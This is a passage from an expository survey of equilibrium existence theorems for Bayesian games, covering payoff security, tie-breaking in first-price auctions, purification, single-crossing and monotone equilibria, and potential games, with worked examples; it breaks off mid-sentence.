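Many such theorems build on Philip Reny's 1999 result for games without private information. A player can secure a payoff $\alpha$ at a strategy profile $\sigma$ if the player has a strategy that earns at least $\alpha$ against all strategies of the others close enough to $\sigma_{-i}$. When profiles $\sigma^k$ converge to $\sigma$ and the payoffs $U_i(\sigma^k)$ converge to numbers $U_i^*$, these limits may differ from $U_i(\sigma)$ because payoffs can jump. Reny calls a game better-reply secure if, whenever $\sigma$ is not an equilibrium, some player $i$ can secure strictly more than $U_i^*$ at $\sigma$.

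This condition replaces continuity in the argument about limits. Suppose that the $\sigma^k$ are approximate equilibria with tolerances that shrink to zero. If $\sigma$ were not an equilibrium, some player could secure more than $U_i^*$ against the others' strategies in $\sigma^k$ for all large $k$. That player's gain would not shrink to zero, which contradicts the shrinking tolerances. Reny proved that a better-reply secure game has an equilibrium if its strategy sets are compact and convex and each player's payoff is quasiconcave in their own strategy. Linear payoffs are quasiconcave, so a Bayesian game in behavioural strategies already meets the requirements other than better-reply security.

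Better-reply security is hard to check directly when strategies are functions on a continuum of types, but two simpler properties together imply it. The first is payoff security, which requires that at every profile $\sigma$, each player can secure at least $U_i(\sigma)-\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon>0$. The second is that the sum of payoffs is upper semicontinuous. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at each point is at least as large as any limit of its values as we approach that point, so it may jump up at a point but not down.

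To see why these two properties are enough, suppose that $\sigma$ is not an equilibrium. Upper semicontinuity gives $\sum_i U_i^* \le \sum_i U_i(\sigma)$. If $U_i(\sigma) > U_i^*$ for some player, that player can secure a payoff close enough to $U_i(\sigma)$ to exceed $U_i^*$. Otherwise $U_i(\sigma) = U_i^*$ for every player. Some player $i$ then has a deviation from $\sigma$ that earns more than $U_i^*$, and can secure a payoff close enough to the deviation's payoff to exceed $U_i^*$ as well.

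### Checking the auction by hand

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean give conditions on the original payoffs $u_i$ that imply both properties for expected payoffs. They call a Bayesian game uniformly payoff secure if, for every player $i$, every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every pure strategy $s_i$, there is a pure strategy $s_i^*$ such that, for all type profiles $t$ and all actions $a_{-i}$ of the others,

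$$u_i\big((s_i^*(t_i),a_{-i}'),t\big) > u_i\big((s_i(t_i),a_{-i}),t\big) - \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } a_{-i}' \text{ close enough to } a_{-i}.$$

The new strategy may depend on the player's own type, but it has to work whatever the others' types and actions are. This extends a condition that Monteiro and Page introduced for games without private information.

In the auction, a bidder can meet this requirement by bidding slightly more. Let $s_i^*$ raise the bid by $\varepsilon/2$ if the value exceeds the original bid by more than $\varepsilon/2$, and otherwise bid 0. In the first case, the new bid costs only $\varepsilon/2$ more and beats every rival bid that the old one beat or tied, even if the rival's bid changes slightly. It is also below the bidder's value, so any extra wins don't lose money. In the second case, the old bid could earn at most $\varepsilon/2$, and a bid of 0 never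 loses money. For example, if a bidder has value 0.8, an original bid of 0.30 and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the new bid is 0.31, which earns 0.49 against every rival bid below 0.31.

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean prove that a Bayesian game with compact action sets and bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies if the game is uniformly payoff secure, the sum $\sum_i u_i(a,t)$ is upper semicontinuous in actions for every $t$, and information is absolutely continuous. The types need no topology.

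The proof of payoff security for expected payoffs first replaces player $i$'s strategy with a pure strategy that does nearly as well against $\sigma_{-i}$. It then uses the corresponding $s_i^*$ and the lowest payoff $s_i^*$ earns when the others' actions shift slightly. The average of this lowest payoff cannot drop suddenly as the others' strategies vary. Absolute continuity serves the same purpose as in the Milgrom–Weber proof.

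Wei He and Nicholas Yannelis proved a similar theorem in 2016. Kojevnikov and Song describe both results as adaptations of Reny's framework. He and Yannelis also assume absolutely continuous information and an upper semicontinuous sum, but they replace uniform payoff security with random disjoint payoff matching. This condition requires that, for each pure strategy, the player has a sequence of alternatives that do at least as well in the limit, whatever the others do. It also requires that no action profile of the others makes the player's payoff jump for infinitely many of these alternatives.

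A bidder who would profit from winning can use the alternatives $b+1$, $b+1/2$, $b+1/3$ and so on, starting with the first allowed bid. The payoff from $b+1/k$ jumps only when the rival bids exactly that amount, so each rival bid causes a jump for at most one alternative. The probability that the rival bids exactly $b+1/k$ therefore tends to zero as $k$ grows, even if the rival makes some bids with positive probability. A 2015 paper by the same two economists covers games with countably many states and uses variations of uniform payoff security instead.

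### Ties between bidders with different values

The condition on the sum fails when a fair coin breaks ties. Suppose the bidders' values are 0.8 and 0.4 and both bid 0.30. On average they earn $0.25$ and $0.05$, for a sum of 0.30. If bidder 1 bids slightly more, bidder 1 wins for certain and the sum is close to 0.50. The sum jumps down at the tie because the bidder who values the painting less sometimes wins the toss. Neither theorem therefore applies to this auction, even though it has the simple equilibrium found above.

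Suppose instead that the auctioneer knows the values and gives the painting to the tied bidder with the higher value. The bidders' payoffs at a tie then sum to the higher value minus the bid, which is the largest limit the sum can have as bids approach the tie. Uniform payoff security still holds by the same argument, so this auction has an equilibrium even if the values are correlated, provided they have a joint density. If ties have probability zero in that equilibrium, it is also an equilibrium when a fair coin breaks ties, because a bidder who would profit from winning a tie can do better by bidding slightly more.

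The sum condition is easier to satisfy if the painting is worth the same to both bidders, since the sum at a tie is then the same whoever wins. But uniform payoff security can fail if this common value depends on what the rival knows. Suppose the painting is worth $(t_1+t_2)/2$ to both bidders, and bidder 1 has type 0.5 and bids 0.5. The painting is then worth between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the rival's type.

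If a rival also bids 0.5 and has type 1, bidder 1 earns 0.125 on average from the tie, but any replacement bid of 0.5 or less would earn nothing if the rival bid slightly more than 0.5. If the rival has type 0 instead, bidder 1 loses 0.125 on average from the tie, and any replacement bid above 0.5 would win for certain and lose at least 0.25. So no single replacement bid works in both cases.

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean therefore require that a bidder's own type and bid determine whether the bidder would rather lose than win. All-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, satisfy this requirement if the prize is never worth less than zero, because winning is then never worse than losing. The theorem covers such auctions with common values and any absolutely continuous information. Wars of attrition, in which contestants compete to hold out longest, also meet the requirement.

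A different tie problem arises when two sellers choose both prices and quantities. Suppose 10 customers each want one unit, seller 1 has 2 units, seller 2 has 10, and both charge the same price. If each seller gets half the customers, they sell only 7 units in total, because 3 of seller 1's 5 customers get nothing. If the prices differed slightly, and customers turned away by the cheaper seller then bought from the other, the sellers would sell 10 units. The sum of profits therefore drops at the tie. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean avoid this by assuming that, when prices are equal, customers whom one seller cannot serve may buy from the other.

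### A Cournot market with a start-up cost

Jumps that depend only on a player's own action are much easier to handle. An example is the earlier game between two Cournot firms with independent uniform costs, now with a start-up cost of the kind that the Milgrom–Weber theorem does not cover. Each firm must pay 1 to produce any positive quantity.

Each firm's profit is still continuous in its rival's output, so a firm can secure nearly its current profit by leaving its own output unchanged, which makes the game uniformly payoff secure. The sum of profits is also upper semicontinuous, because it jumps up when a firm produces nothing and avoids the start-up cost. An equilibrium therefore exists.

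We can also find one explicitly. If the rival's average output is $m$, a firm with cost $c$ that produces at all should produce $(4-c-m)/2$. Its profit before the start-up cost is the square of that quantity, so it produces only if the quantity is at least 1, which means $c \le 2-m$. For both firms to use the same cut-off $c^* = 2-m$, average output must satisfy

$$2-c^* = \int_0^{c^*} \frac{2+c^*-c}{2}\,dc = c^* + \frac{(c^*)^2}{4},$$

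which gives $c^* = 2\sqrt6 - 4 \approx 0.899$. Firms with lower costs produce about $1.449 - c/2$, and firms with higher costs shut down. At the cut-off, output falls from 1 to 0.

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean prove existence for any number of firms when price is continuous in total output, total cost is lower semicontinuous in outputs, and information is absolutely continuous. Lower semicontinuity means that where cost jumps, its value at the jump can't be higher than the values it approaches from nearby outputs. A pollution tax on firms that produce more than 1 unit satisfies this condition, because a firm that produces exactly 1 does not pay. A tax on firms that produce 1 unit or more violates it, and a firm might then have no best quantity because it wants to produce as close to 1 as possible without reaching it.

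### When the sum of payoffs drops

A second theorem by Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean covers some games where the sum of payoffs jumps down, including a contest in which two players make contributions $x_1$ and $x_2$ to win a political favour worth $v(t)$ to either of them. In one version, player 1 wins with probability $x_1^3/(x_1^3+x_2^3)$ if both contribute. If only one player contributes, the official grants that player the favour with probability $1/2$ and otherwise withholds it. If $x_1 = 1$ and player 2's contribution shrinks to zero, the sum of payoffs approaches $v(t)-1$, but it drops to $v(t)/2 - 1$ when player 2 contributes nothing.

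The second theorem looks instead at the sum of the gains that players would make by deviating one at a time,

$$\sum_i \big[u_i\big((s_i(t_i),a_{-i}),t\big) - u_i(a,t)\big].$$

Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean's condition, uniform diagonal security, requires that for every profile of pure strategies $s$, there is another profile $s^*$ whose total gain near any action profile $a$ is at least nearly as large as the total gain from $s$ at $a$. When information is absolutely continuous, this condition guarantees an equilibrium. In the contest, player 2's tiny contribution raises player 1's payoff by the same amount before and after player 1 switches to another positive contribution, so the jump cancels out of player 1's gain.

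It does not cancel in the auction where a fair coin breaks ties. With values 0.8 and 0.4 and both bids at 0.30, deviations to 0.31 would earn the two bidders 0.49 and 0.09, for a total gain of 0.28 over the 0.30 they earn at the tie. If bidder 1 already bids slightly more than 0.30, the two bidders together earn almost 0.50, and no pair of deviations can earn much more than 0.60, so the total gain is at most about 0.10.

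Two more recent conditions do allow such drops. Allison and Lepore (2024), in *Invariant Equilibrium in Discontinuous Bayesian Games*, compare games that have the same players, actions and information but may have different payoffs, for instance at ties. Their matching condition requires that each player can get arbitrarily close to the highest payoff available near any action profile in any of these games. For behavioural strategies, one replacement must work against everything the others might do, as the slightly higher bid does in the auction.

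Their other condition, weak efficiency, requires that players receive their highest nearby payoffs whenever all of them can do so at once. If both tied bidders would profit from winning, they can't both receive those payoffs, so the condition doesn't restrict how the tie is broken. If only one would profit, that bidder must win. The auctioneer could therefore toss a coin when bidders with values of 0.8 and 0.4 tie at 0.30, even though the sum of payoffs drops, but not if the second bidder's value were 0.2. An auction with this rule has an equilibrium. Allison and Lepore show that this equilibrium is also an equilibrium of any other game in the class that gives every player the highest nearby payoff wherever the first game does.

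Bhowmik and Yannelis (2025), in *Carathéodory-Type Selection and Random Fixed Point Theorems for Discontinuous Correspondences*, replace continuity with an abstract condition on set-valued maps, the continuous inclusion property. Roughly, near each point where such a map is nonempty, it must contain a smaller map that does not suddenly lose values. They use this property to derive a theorem on Bayesian equilibrium, but checking it from an auction's rules is harder than checking the effect of a slightly higher bid.

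### An auction that no coin can rescue

In 2002, Matthew Jackson, Leo Simon, Jeroen Swinkels and William Zame studied a first-price auction in which whether an equilibrium exists depends on how the auctioneer breaks ties. The bidders' types are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and the object is worth $5 + t_1 - 4t_2$ to bidder 1 and $5 + t_2 - 4t_1$ to bidder 2. The object's value to a bidder rises with their own type and falls four times as fast with their rival's. They claimed that the auction has no equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that ignores types.

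The claim was slightly too strong. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2004) corrected it in *Supplement to Corrigendum to "Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information"*, crediting Andreas Blume with a counterexample. In it, bidder 1 wins all ties and bidder 2 always bids 3.5. Bidder 1 bids 3.5 if $t_1 \ge 1/2$ and $3.5 - \varepsilon t_1$ otherwise, for some small $\varepsilon$.

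Bidder 1 expects to earn $5 + t_1 - 2 - 3.5 = t_1 - 1/2$ from winning, so bidder 1 wants to win exactly when $t_1 \ge 1/2$. Bidder 2 wins against the lower half of bidder 1's types, whose average is $1/4$, and earns $t_2 + 1/2$ on average from those wins. If bidder 2 also outbid the upper half, it would lose money on the additional wins. If bidder 2 bid below 3.5, it would save very little and lose to bidder 1's lowest types, against whom winning is most profitable.

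The original claim is correct if the tie-breaking rule gives both bidders some chance of winning. To rule out every tie-breaking rule that ignores types, Jackson and colleagues changed the auction so that, with some probability below $1/200$, the auctioneer has two objects instead of one. In that case, the auctioneer draws a number uniformly from $[0,6]$ and gives a free object to each bidder who bid more than that number. A higher bid now always increases the chance of getting an object, so bids cannot fall as a bidder's own type rises.

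The proof first shows that both bidders have the same lowest bid $b$, that $b$ is below 4.75, and that each bids $b$ with positive probability. If one bidder bid $b$ with probability zero, the other's lowest types would gain by bidding slightly more than $b$. They would then beat only rivals with types near zero, against whom the object is worth almost 5.

Suppose that at a tie each bidder has some chance of winning. A type of bidder 1 that bids $b$ cannot lose money by winning the tie, since it would then do better to bid slightly less. Any higher type that also bids $b$ therefore profits from winning the tie, so it would rather bid slightly more and win for certain. This is a contradiction, so one bidder, say bidder 1, must win every tie.

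Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the highest types of the two bidders that bid $b$. Bidder 1's tied types average $\tau_1/2$, so $b$ must be at least $5 + \tau_2 - 2\tau_1$, or some of bidder 2's tied types would gain by outbidding them. If $\tau_2 < 1$, bidder 2's types just above $\tau_2$ would bid more than $b$, but they could lower their bids almost to $b$ and lose only the wins against types above $\tau_1$, which are worth less than $b$. So $\tau_2 = 1$, all of bidder 2's types bid $b$, and $b \ge 6 - 2\tau_1 \ge 4$. But then bidder 1's lowest type wins an object worth only $5 - 4\cdot\tfrac12 = 3$ on average and would rather bid less.

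### From whole cents to a continuum

The original auction does have an equilibrium with ties broken by a fair coin if bids must be in whole cents. Types below about 0.515 bid 3.50 and higher types bid 3.51. A high type beats every low type and ties with other high types, while a low type can win only by a coin toss against another low type. Both bids earn the same at the cut-off, and higher types prefer 3.51 because it wins more often. A bid of 3.52 would win for certain but earn $t_i - 0.52$, which is less than any type earns in equilibrium, and a bid below 3.50 never wins.

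As the grid of bids gets finer, similar equilibria exist in which the two bids get closer together and the cut-off approaches $1/2$. In the limit, everyone bids 3.50 and the auctioneer always tosses the coin. A bidder then expects to earn $(t_i - 1/2)/2$. Types below $1/2$ lose money and would bid less, while types above $1/2$ would bid more, so the limit is not an equilibrium. On every grid, high types beat low types by bidding a cent or a fraction of a cent more. In the limit, their bids are equal, so the order of the bids no longer determines who wins.

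Letting bidders announce their types can restore this order. Suppose everyone bids 3.50 and announces a type. If one bidder announces at least $1/2$ and the other announces less, the higher announcement wins the tie. Otherwise, the auctioneer tosses a coin. A bidder who truthfully announces a high type earns $\tfrac34 t_i - \tfrac18$, and one who truthfully announces a low type earns $\tfrac14 t_i + \tfrac18$.

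The first amount is larger exactly when $t_i > 1/2$, so no one gains by lying. A bidder who outbid everyone would earn less than $t_i - 1/2$, and one who bid less would earn nothing. Truthful bidders earn at least $1/8$, and at least $1/8$ more than they could by outbidding everyone. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium. They remain one in the modified auction because the small chance of a free object is worth too little to outweigh these differences.

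Similarly, the general theorem of Jackson, Simon, Swinkels and Zame allows the outcome to depend on the types that players announce when their actions lead to a tie or otherwise leave the outcome indeterminate. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean explain that the theorem assumes compact metric type sets and payoffs continuous in types, and that Balder later extended it to types without a topology. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium under some suitable rule for ties, but not under a rule fixed in advance. This limitation matters when a principal chooses an auction's rules before the agents bid.

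With private values, a bidder who might tie can often do better by bidding slightly more, so the limit of equilibria on finer and finer bid grids may have no ties that affect payoffs. Limit arguments work especially well when bids rise with types. Reny and Zamir (2004) prove that equilibria with nondecreasing bids exist in first-price auctions with asymmetric bidders, interdependent values and affiliated information (a form of positive correlation).

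## Equilibria in which no one randomises

The Milgrom–Weber theorem guarantees an equilibrium only if players can randomise. Many applications need a pure equilibrium, in which each type chooses a single action. An auction theorist, for example, wants a rule that turns values into bids. People also rarely use randomising devices to make decisions, as He and colleagues note. The Cournot firms never randomise because each has a single best quantity at every cost. When types can be indifferent between several actions, proving that a pure equilibrium exists requires a different argument.

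### Two neighbours and a streetlight

Two neighbours would each gain 1 from a streetlight. Either can provide it by paying a private cost $c_i$, and the two costs are independent and uniform on $[0,2]$. If both pay, both bear their costs but they get only one light. Palfrey and Rosenthal studied games of this kind.

If neighbour 2 pays with probability $z$, neighbour 1 earns $1-c_1$ by paying and $z$ on average by not paying. Neighbour 1 therefore pays if $c_1$ is below the cutoff $1-z$. When neighbour 2 uses a cutoff $x_2$, $z$ equals $x_2/2$, so the cutoffs must satisfy

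$$x_1 = 1 - \frac{x_2}{2}, \qquad x_2 = 1 - \frac{x_1}{2}.$$

The only solution is $x_1 = x_2 = 2/3$. Each neighbour pays with probability $1/3$, and they get a streetlight with probability $5/9$.

Suppose instead that both costs are $2/3$ and both neighbours know it. This game has an equilibrium in which each pays with probability $1/3$, since paying and not paying then both earn $1/3$. With private costs, each neighbour's choice is just as unpredictable to the other, but neither randomises because each choice is determined by the neighbour's own cost.

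### Replacing coins with types

Radner and Rosenthal (1982), in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, proved that a game with finitely many players and actions has a pure equilibrium if each player's type is atomless and independent of the other players' types and payoffs. A numerical type is atomless if no single value has positive probability.

The proof starts from an equilibrium with randomisation and removes the randomisation, a step known as purification. Suppose a player's type is uniform on $[0,1]$, and types between 0.4 and 0.6 are indifferent between $L$ and $R$ and toss a fair coin. Suppose instead that the indifferent types below 0.5 choose $L$ and the other indifferent types choose $R$. Each type still plays optimally, and the player chooses $L$ with the same overall probability. The other players care only about that probability, so their best replies don't change.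 A 1951 theorem by Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz shows that such a division of types exists for any finite number of actions, even if the probabilities vary with type.

Milgrom and Weber allowed some correlation between types. According to Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, they assumed that types are atomless and independent given a state with finitely many values, and that each player's payoff depends only on the actions, the state and the player's own type. The pure strategy now has to match the mixed strategy's probability of each action in every state. This is still a finite list of requirements, so purification still works.

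With more general correlation, each of an opponent's types can have its own beliefs, and the list becomes infinite. Radner and Rosenthal illustrate this with a game of matching pennies in which the types are uniform on the triangle $0 \le t_1 \le t_2 \le 1$ and don't affect payoffs. Player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if their coins match and nothing otherwise. The types have a joint density, so the Milgrom–Weber theorem applies, and in one equilibrium both players toss fair coins.

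No equilibrium is pure. Either player can hold player 1's expected payoff at $1/2$ by tossing a fair coin, so player 1 earns exactly $1/2$ in every equilibrium. Type $t_1$ believes that $t_2$ is uniform on $[t_1,1]$ and can choose whichever face player 2 is more likely to show. Player 1 would therefore earn more than $1/2$ unless player 2 showed heads on exactly half of $[t_1,1]$ for almost every $t_1$. By subtraction, player 2 would have to show heads on half of every interval of types. No pure strategy does this, because any set of types with positive probability fills nearly all of some short interval.

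Purification can also fail when types are independent but affect other players' payoffs, because it preserves how often a player chooses each action but not which types choose it. This problem is closely related to the one with correlated types, because multiplying payoffs by the density of the prior, as in the Milgrom–Weber proof, turns correlated types into independent types that affect everyone's payoffs.

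Wei He and Yeneng Sun allow both complications in *Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, provided each type contains enough detail irrelevant to the other players' density-weighted payoffs. In the triangle game, for example, each player might also see a random number unrelated to the game. Choosing heads when this number is below $1/2$ would be a pure strategy, but it would look like a coin toss to the other player.

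### Why a continuum of actions defeats purification

Khan, Rath and Sun (1999), in *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria*, found a two-player game that has an equilibrium with randomisation but no pure one. The game meets the usual conditions for purification except that each player chooses from the interval $[-1,1]$. Types are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and each player's payoff is continuous and depends only on the actions and that player's own type.

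A simpler game of the same kind shows what goes wrong. Player 1's type $t$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and player 2's type is irrelevant. Both choose numbers in $[-1,1]$. Player 2 receives

$$h(a_1,a_2) = \operatorname{sgn}(a_2)\; a_1 \max\{0,\, |a_2|-|a_1|\},$$

and player 1 receives $-\big|t-|a_1|\big| - h(a_1,a_2)$. Player 1 thus wants an action of size $t$, but also wants player 2 to earn little. If player 1's small actions tend to be positive, player 2 can profit from a positive action, and if they tend to be negative, from a negative one.

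In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses $t$ or $-t$ with equal probability, and player 2 chooses 0. Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 this way, and player 2 can guarantee 0 by choosing 0. The two payoffs sum to $-\big|t-|a_1|\big|$, which is never positive. So in every equilibrium both players have an expected payoff of 0, and almost every type of player 1 chooses $t$ or $-t$.

Suppose player 1 does this without randomising, and let $\epsilon(t)$ be the sign that type $t$ chooses. Player 2 must be unable to profit from either $b$ or $-b$, for every $b$ between 0 and 1, which requires

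$$\int_0^b \epsilon(t)\, t\,(b-t)\, dt = 0.$$

Differentiating twice gives $\epsilon(b)\,b = 0$ for almost every $b$, which is impossible because $\epsilon(b)$ is $1$ or $-1$. If actions came in steps of 0.1, an interval of types would want each size, and half of them could choose the positive sign and half the negative. With a continuum of actions, only one type wants each size, and without randomising it can choose only one sign.

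One solution is to assume richer type spaces. *On the existence of pure-strategy equilibria in games with private information* (Khan and Zhang, 2014) shows that pure equilibria exist if the type spaces are saturated, a property that the unit interval with its uniform distribution lacks. It also shows that saturation is necessary if every game in its class with uncountable action sets is to have a pure equilibrium.

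He and colleagues keep ordinary type spaces and restrict payoffs instead. They require each density-weighted payoff to be a finite sum of products. In each product, one factor depends only on actions and coarse information about types, and the other doesn't depend on actions. Each player can then use the rest of their information instead of tossing a coin. In the game above, player 1 would need only an irrelevant random number to decide between $t$ and $-t$. They prove that their condition is both necessary and sufficient for pure equilibria to exist in general.

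### Strategies that rise with type

Purification starts from an arbitrary equilibrium. Athey instead looks for an equilibrium in which higher types choose higher actions. In the streetlight game, a neighbour gains $1-z-c$ by paying. This gain falls as the cost $c$ rises, so the best reply is always to pay when the cost is below some cutoff. If we count low costs as high types, this strategy is nondecreasing.

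Athey's single-crossing condition generalises this property to games in which types and actions are numbers. Whenever the other players use nondecreasing strategies and one type of a player prefers a higher action to a lower one, every higher type of that player must prefer it too. The types need a bounded joint density, but they can be correlated, and a player's type can affect other players' payoffs.

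Suppose the neighbours' costs have the joint density $\tfrac14[1+(c_1-1)(c_2-1)]$. A neighbour with a low cost now thinks the other is more likely to have a low cost too, and so to pay. This makes paying less attractive to low-cost types, but the gain from paying still falls with cost, so single crossing holds. The equilibrium cutoff drops from 0.67 to about 0.61.

Stronger correlation can violate the condition. Suppose neighbour 1's cost equals neighbour 2's plus a symmetric random error smaller than 0.01, and neighbour 2 pays when their cost is below $2/3$. Neighbour 1's best reply is then no longer a cutoff. Neighbour 1 doesn't pay at a cost of 0.6, because neighbour 2 is certain to pay, but does pay at 0.7, because neighbour 2 is certain not to. At 1.1, neighbour 1 doesn't pay because the light isn't worth the cost.

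When there are finitely many actions, a nondecreasing strategy is a step function, completely described by the types at which it jumps. With $M+1$ actions, there are $M$ jump points, some of which coincide if the player skips an action. The possible lists of jump points form a compact convex set in $M$ dimensions. Expected payoffs are continuous in the jump points because a small shift changes the actions of few types.

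Kakutani's theorem also requires the set of optimal lists to be convex, and Athey uses single crossing to prove this. With two actions, if cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6 are both optimal, then almost every type in between is indifferent, so a cutoff of 0.5 is also optimal. With more actions, the proof uses the fact that an action optimal for two types is optimal for every type between them. Averaging the jump points changes only the types at which the player switches actions, so it never prescribes an unavailable action.

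To handle a continuum of actions, Athey takes equilibria of games with finer and finer grids of actions. By Helly's selection theorem, any sequence of nondecreasing functions with common bounds has a subsequence that converges to a nondecreasing function. If payoffs are continuous in actions, the limit of the equilibrium strategies along such a subsequence is a pure equilibrium. Athey extends the argument to first-price auctions by showing that ties have probability zero in the limit.

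Economists can often check single crossing from the payoffs and the distribution of types. If types are affiliated, for example, it holds when payoffs are supermodular, which means roughly that a player gains more from raising their action when other players' actions or anyone's type is higher. It also holds when payoffs are positive and their logarithms are supermodular. Suppose firms sell differentiated products, and firm $i$ with unit cost $t_i$ earns $(a_i-t_i)D_i(a)$ when prices are $a$. The logarithm of its profit is $\ln(a_i-t_i)+\ln D_i(a)$. Raising the firm's price increases the first term by more when its cost is higher, and for many standard demand functions it reduces the second term by less when rivals' prices are higher.

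*Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information* (McAdams, 2003) extends the result to types and actions with several components, such as bids for several units of a good. The extension also requires quasi-supermodularity, which means roughly that if raising one component of an action is worthwhile when the others are low, it is still worthwhile when they are high.

Much of both proofs is devoted to showing that sets of best replies are convex. *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (Reny, 2011) shows that convexity is unnecessary. Let $s$ be a nondecreasing best reply and $\bar s$ the largest one. A player can follow $s$ below any threshold type and $\bar s$ above it. Each type still plays optimally, and the combined strategy is nondecreasing because $\bar s$ is never below $s$. Lowering the threshold from the highest type to the lowest gradually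 turns $s$ into $\bar s$. The set of best replies is therefore contractible, meaning that it can be continuously shrunk to a point within itself. A 1946 fixed-point theorem by Eilenberg and Montgomery applies to contractible sets.

Reny's theorem requires each player to have a nondecreasing best reply whenever the others use nondecreasing strategies. If a player has two such best replies, taking the higher action at each type must give another best reply. The analyst can choose the order on types. McAdams found an auction for several units with risk-averse bidders that has no monotone equilibrium under the usual order, which ranks one type above another only if every component is at least as high. Reny proves that such auctions have a monotone equilibrium under a different order.

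The theorem doesn't require absolutely continuous information, and it can apply even if two players see the same uniformly distributed number. Nondecreasing strategies cannot oscillate like $s_n$. They converge at almost every type, so players whose actions match along a sequence of such strategies still match in the limit.

A monotone equilibrium can still be implausible. *Monotone Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2025) gives the example of a first-price auction with bids in whole numbers from 0 to 8, where bidder 1's value is uniform on $[0,5]$ and bidder 2's on $[7,8]$. In one monotone equilibrium, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. But bidder 1 never does better by bidding 5 than by bidding 0, and does worse if bidder 2 bids low by mistake. The paper shows that single crossing doesn't guarantee a monotone equilibrium that is robust to small mistakes. When types and actions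 are one-dimensional and payoffs are continuous, the stronger condition that the gain from choosing a higher action never falls as the type rises does guarantee one.

### Games with a potential

The streetlight game has another useful property. Let $a_i = 1$ if neighbour $i$ pays and 0 otherwise, and define

$$P(a,c) = \max\{a_1,a_2\} - a_1c_1 - a_2c_2.$$

If one neighbour changes their action, $P$ changes by exactly as much as that neighbour's payoff. A function with this property is a Bayesian potential. Any strategy profile that maximises its expected value is an equilibrium, because a player who could gain by deviating could also raise the potential. With independent costs and cutoffs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the expected potential is

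$$\frac{x_1+x_2}{2} - \frac{x_1^2+x_1x_2+x_2^2}{4},$$

which is largest when both cutoffs are $2/3$. This doesn't maximise the neighbours' combined payoff, because $P$ counts the value of the light only once. Their combined expected payoff is $8/9$ in equilibrium, but would be 1 if both used a cutoff of 1.

With a continuum of types, it isn't obvious that any pure strategy profile maximises the expected potential, since a sequence of ever better profiles may oscillate like $s_n$. In *Pure-strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Potential Games with Absolutely Continuous Information*, Einy and Haimanko (2022) begin by allowing randomisation. If information is absolutely continuous, action sets are compact and the potential is upper semicontinuous in actions, Balder's methods show that some profile of behavioural strategies maximises the expected potential.

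They then remove the randomisation one player at a time. With the others' strategies fixed, the expected potential is linear in player 1's strategy, so player 1's maximising strategies form a compact convex set. Such a set has an extreme point, a strategy that isn't the average of two others in the set. If an extreme strategy randomised on a set of types with positive probability, player 1 could shift a little probability towards some actions at those types, or away from them. The original strategy would be the average of these two, so both would have to be maximisers, and the original would not be extreme. Player 1 therefore has a pure maximising strategy, and the same argument applies to the other players.

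The proof needs neither independent nor atomless types, because it only has to preserve the maximum of one function, whereas purification has to preserve every player's incentives. In the streetlight game with nearly equal costs, single crossing fails but the potential is unchanged, so a pure equilibrium must exist if the costs have a joint density. In one such equilibrium, neighbour 1 pays at any cost up to 1 and neighbour 2 never pays.

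The theorem also covers the Cournot game with a start-up cost, even if the firms' costs are correlated, because the potential jumps up when a firm shuts down. It doesn't cover matching pennies, where four profitable deviations lead back to the starting point. This can't happen in a game with a potential, because every profitable deviation raises the potential.

Einy and Haimanko's earlier theorem on concave potentials doesn't need the condition on information. It requires convex compact action sets and a potential that is concave and upper semicontinuous in actions. The proof uses the weak topology on pure strategies, in which $s_n$ converges to the strategy that always chooses 0. In this limit the payoff $a^2$ falls from 1 to 0, but the concave payoff $-a^2$ rises from $-1$ to 0. Averaging out oscillations can't lower the expected value of a concave function, so the expected potential is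 upper semicontinuous and has a maximum in pure strategies.

In one of their examples, two players each want to choose an action close to an unknown state $\theta$ and close to the other's action:

$$u_i = -\alpha(a_i-\theta)^2 - (1-\alpha)(a_1-a_2)^2, \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

The game has the concave potential $-\alpha(a_1-\theta)^2-\alpha(a_2-\theta)^2-(1-\alpha)(a_1-a_2)^2$. If the action sets are bounded and the state is square-integrable, a pure equilibrium exists whether the players see independent signals, the same signal or any combination of private and public signals.

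Cournot games with linear demand also have a concave potential, but only if the linear price formula applies at every output the firms can choose. In our example, the limit of 2 on each firm's output keeps the price from falling below zero. Einy and Haimanko warn that if the price is instead held at zero when the formula would make it negative, a pure equilibrium may not exist, even with only two states.

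### Equilibria that vary continuously with type

Equilibria are easier to compute when strategies are continuous, meaning that small changes in type lead to small changes in action. For instance, the strategies can be approximated with polynomials. In 2003, Adam Meirowitz used Schauder's theorem to prove that continuous equilibria exist if, among other conditions, the players' best replies are equicontinuous. But he remarked that this condition is likely to fail or be hard to verify.

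*Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games* derives equicontinuity from conditions on payoffs. Suppose that choosing an action at distance $d$ from the best one lowers the expected payoff by at least $\alpha d^2$, and that changing the type by $\delta$ changes the expected payoff from any action by at most $\tau\delta$. At the original type, the new best action is then at most $2\tau\delta$ worse than the old one. The best action therefore moves by at most $\sqrt{2\tau\delta/\alpha}$, whatever strategies the other players use. The first condition holds if payoffs are strongly concave in the player's own action, meaning that their curvature never falls below some positive number.

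Su and Xu (2025), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, obtain a sharper bound from marginal payoffs. Suppose player $i$'s marginal payoff falls by at least $\sigma_i$ for each unit by which the player's own action rises, and changes by at most $\tau_{ij}$ for each unit by which player $j$'s action changes. If

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\tau_{ij} < \sigma_i$$

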